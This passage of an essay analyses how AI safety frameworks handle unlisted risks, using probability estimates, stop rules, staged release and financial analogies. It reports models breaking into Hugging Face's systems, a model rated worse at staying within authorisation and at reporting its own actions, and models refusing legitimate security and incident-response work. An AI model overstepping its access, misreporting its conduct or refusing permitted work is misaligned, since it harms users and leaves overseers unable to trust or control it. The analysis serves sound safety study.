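The result depends on how analysts sort the reports. The estimate is zero if they file all 200 under "AI incident", because no type then appears only once, and 100% if they treat every report as its own type. They need to choose categories that matter for safety, for instance by grouping incidents that the same safeguard would have prevented. Even a good estimate covers only how often new types will appear, not how much harm they will do, and one new type could do more harm than all 200 reported incidents together.

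A more serious weakness is that the next report has to come from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose the 200 reports are about chatbots, and the developer then releases agents that can use a computer. Agents soon account for 30% of reports, and 40% of those are of new types. The chance that the next report is new is now

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 6% ≈ 16%

The estimate from the old file would still be 6%. An analyst could update it after enough reports about agents had arrived, but the agents would already have caused the reported incidents.

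Ziosi and colleagues also caution that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they contain the incidents that attracted attention, not necessarily the most common or harmful ones. The databases also omit incidents that nobody has noticed. Anthropic took about seven months to find its own January intrusion, so a Good–Turing estimate made that spring would have left it out.

### Giving "something else" a probability

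In Bayesian reasoning, the probabilities of all possible explanations must add up to 100%, so an analyst includes a *catch-all hypothesis*, "none of the above", to cover any that are not listed. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" is a catch-all for accidents.

Suppose a developer estimates that a new model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous tendency on the developer's list, and a 5% chance of having one that is not. The model then passes its safety tests. The developer designed these tests for the listed dangers, so assume that an unlisted danger has no effect on the result.

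| Possibility | Before the tests | Chance of passing | After the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious danger | 75% | 95% | 91.3% |
| A listed danger | 20% | 10% | 2.6% |
| An unlisted danger | 5% | 95% | 6.1% |

The overall risk falls from 25% to 8.7%, so the tests were worth doing. But the chance of an unlisted danger rises slightly, because the tests mostly ruled out the listed ones. About 70% of the remaining risk now comes from unlisted dangers, and further tests of the same kind would not reduce that risk.

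The weak point is the 95% in the last row. If a model with an unlisted danger had only a 10% chance of passing, the final probability would be 0.7% instead of 6.1%. To choose between 95% and 10%, the analyst has to say how a danger that nobody has described would affect a test. The correct figure is an average over all the dangers missing from the list, so calculating it would require knowing what those dangers are.

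The 5% starting figure is also hard to justify. A developer could base it on a track record from another field, such as the ratios of total to known risk for rockets, but those ratios ranged from about 1 to 10 and may not apply to AI models.

A developer can still ask how large the catch-all risk would have to be to change its decision. In the earlier example of eight scenarios with a combined risk of 0.8%, a limit of 1% leaves 0.2% for everything else. If nobody is willing to defend a figure below 0.2%, the safety case has failed, and the developer doesn't need to settle whether the true figure is 1% or 5%.

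### Stopping without knowing the cause

Some protections don't depend on such estimates. A company that stops a training run prevents the harm the run would have gone on to cause, including kinds of harm nobody had thought of, but it is difficult to decide when to stop.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. The rule is therefore triggered only by capabilities on a list, and it depends on the company's judgment of what is sufficient.

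OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter rule that the company added after the Hugging Face break-in. If monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they don't know what the model was doing or why. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

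By November OpenAI could stop a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. But OpenAI's August target for issuing an alert was also 30 minutes. If both 30-minute targets still apply, up to an hour can pass before anyone gives the instruction. The 35 seconds are then about 1% of the total, so a faster switch would save almost no time. OpenAI has removed the human delay in one case, by stopping the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

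OpenAI also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, confirming on 28 September 2026 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within what users had authorised and one on reporting its own actions.

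Both tests were already on OpenAI's list, so the company stopped because of problems it had foreseen. But withholding the model also protected the public from any unlisted harm it might have caused after release. Suppose that 60% of models with an unlisted danger would fail the listed tests, as would 5% of safe models. A company that shelves every model that fails would avoid 60% of the unlisted risk to customers without ever identifying it, but would also shelve 5% of its safe models. This works only if listed and unlisted faults tend to occur together, and it does not prevent harm during development.

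Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. I think Jackson is right, even if OpenAI judged this model well, because a company that can stop a release can also choose not to.

Staff at the London Metal Exchange switched off their price bands just when prices spiked, and Mylius's late shutdown involves similar pressure. A stop rule is more reliable if someone with no stake in the release can enforce it.

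Companies also disagree about when to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August because it could not rule out a critical danger, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Unlike OpenAI's decision, Anthropic's position depends on its argument being complete. But OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August under its own new requirements, so its pause protected people only as long as the company chose.

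### Staged release and expiry dates

Releasing a model to a few users first limits the damage from any fault, listed or not. If 10,000 people use a model for 30 days without a serious incident, that is 300,000 days of use, and the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one incident per 100,000 days. A rate just under that limit would mean about one incident a day with 100,000 users, but almost 100 a day with ten million. The evidence therefore supports a tenfold expansion much better than a thousandfold one, and only if later users resemble the early ones.

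Restrictions can also cause harm. OpenAI limited Astra's release in September because of concerns about hacking, and Fortune (2026) points out that the model might refuse legitimate security work. When Hugging Face was responding to the break-in by OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models refused to help, so the company used an open Chinese model instead.

An expiry date deals with changes that come after approval. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet EU and California rules, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company will reassess its model reports at least every six months, or sooner if capabilities change. That is a long time in this field. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months.

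A review date is also weaker than an expiry date, because the model stays in use if the review is late. If approval expires, the model goes out of use until someone renews the argument, so delay no longer favours the developer. OpenAI has moved towards this for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

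### What replaces a default fund?

A default fund pays out whatever the cause of a member's failure, whether rain in Norway or a war in Ukraine. A typical AI safety framework has no equivalent. Stelling and colleagues list the usual contents as risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards, commitments to pause and governance arrangements. The list does not include money set aside for the people a model harms.

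The nearest equivalent is spare capacity. A developer with cash in reserve can afford to delay a model, and one with spare staff and computing power can investigate an alarm without abandoning other safety work. According to Collman, Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause in training, but dropped that promise from its March 2025 policy. The promise was useful because a company that cannot afford to stop training will find it hard to follow its own rules about when to stop.

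The comparison with CCPs fails in several ways. A CCP's losses are financial, so a fund can cover them. OpenAI's governance framework, as Blockport describes it, covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in property damage, and a fund could repair only the property damage. Insurance has the same limit, because it changes who pays for harm but doesn't prevent it.

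CCPs also learn their losses quickly, because they can compare margin with market prices every trading day. An AI developer may not know for months that its model has broken into someone's computer. With so little data, the developer could not work out how large a fund to hold.

Finally, a CCP can close a position, as Nasdaq did when it sold the risk in Einar Aas's portfolio within two days, at a high price. A developer can switch off its own model, but it cannot auction off stolen data or code already running in customers' products. Clearing members also agree in advance to share losses, whereas the people harmed by a model may have had no dealings with its developer.

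Limits on exposure carry over better to AI. The nickel market's daily price limit caps a trader's daily loss whatever the cause, and a developer can similarly restrict what an agent can affect. An agent that can spend at most $500 a day from one account cannot lose more than that in a day through the account, whether it is misaligned, mistaken or under an attacker's control. It can still do harm through other channels, so someone has to list those channels and set a limit for each.

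### Can better frameworks justify confidence?

Collman and colleagues think current frameworks cannot deal with outcomes that nobody listed. They wrote their critique for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the views are their own. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a developer should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and have some protection against the ones it still can't detect. They find that the frameworks do best at the first task and mostly leave out the last.

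One of their examples is Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive AI. The March 2025 policy left it out because Anthropic did not yet understand it well enough, but the policy also promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed substantial risk. Their objection is sound, because not understanding a danger is no evidence that it is small. They judged documents from early 2025 and before. Anthropic has since stated the completeness claim openly, but it still offers little support for it.

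They also argue that covering 99% of the ways to attack a system can leave it defended only 1% of the time. A 1% gap lets through 1% of failures that occur at random, but an attacker who searches for the gap will get through almost every time. An incomplete list therefore matters more when a model looks for gaps than when it causes harm by accident. The models in the 2026 incidents were somewhere in between, since they persisted with a task and did harm along the way.

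Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numerical estimates of total risk, including unknown dangers, and the level of risk at which they would stop. The catch-all example suggests that any such estimate would be very uncertain. Publishing one is still better than leaving it unstated, because critics can then challenge it and check whether the developer keeps to its own limit. But the same uncertainty applies to Collman and colleagues' own view that disaster is very likely. They cannot derive that view from a list of known dangers either, and they base it on general arguments about what superintelligent systems would do.

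Frameworks are worth improving even without confidence that they are complete. Mylius argues that better hazard analysis helps even a company that will deploy without a rigorous safety case, because the company will at least know more about the risks it is taking. Outsiders can help too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes placing assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company. These assessors can talk to employees and see how the company works, so they have a better chance of noticing a missing scenario than reviewers who have only a finished report.

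A company could undo these gains by treating a better framework as permission to deploy more. If improvements cut the risk of each deployment by 30% but lead the company to deploy twice as much, total risk rises by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). The improvements are worth making, but they lower total risk only if the company also limits how much risk it takes on.
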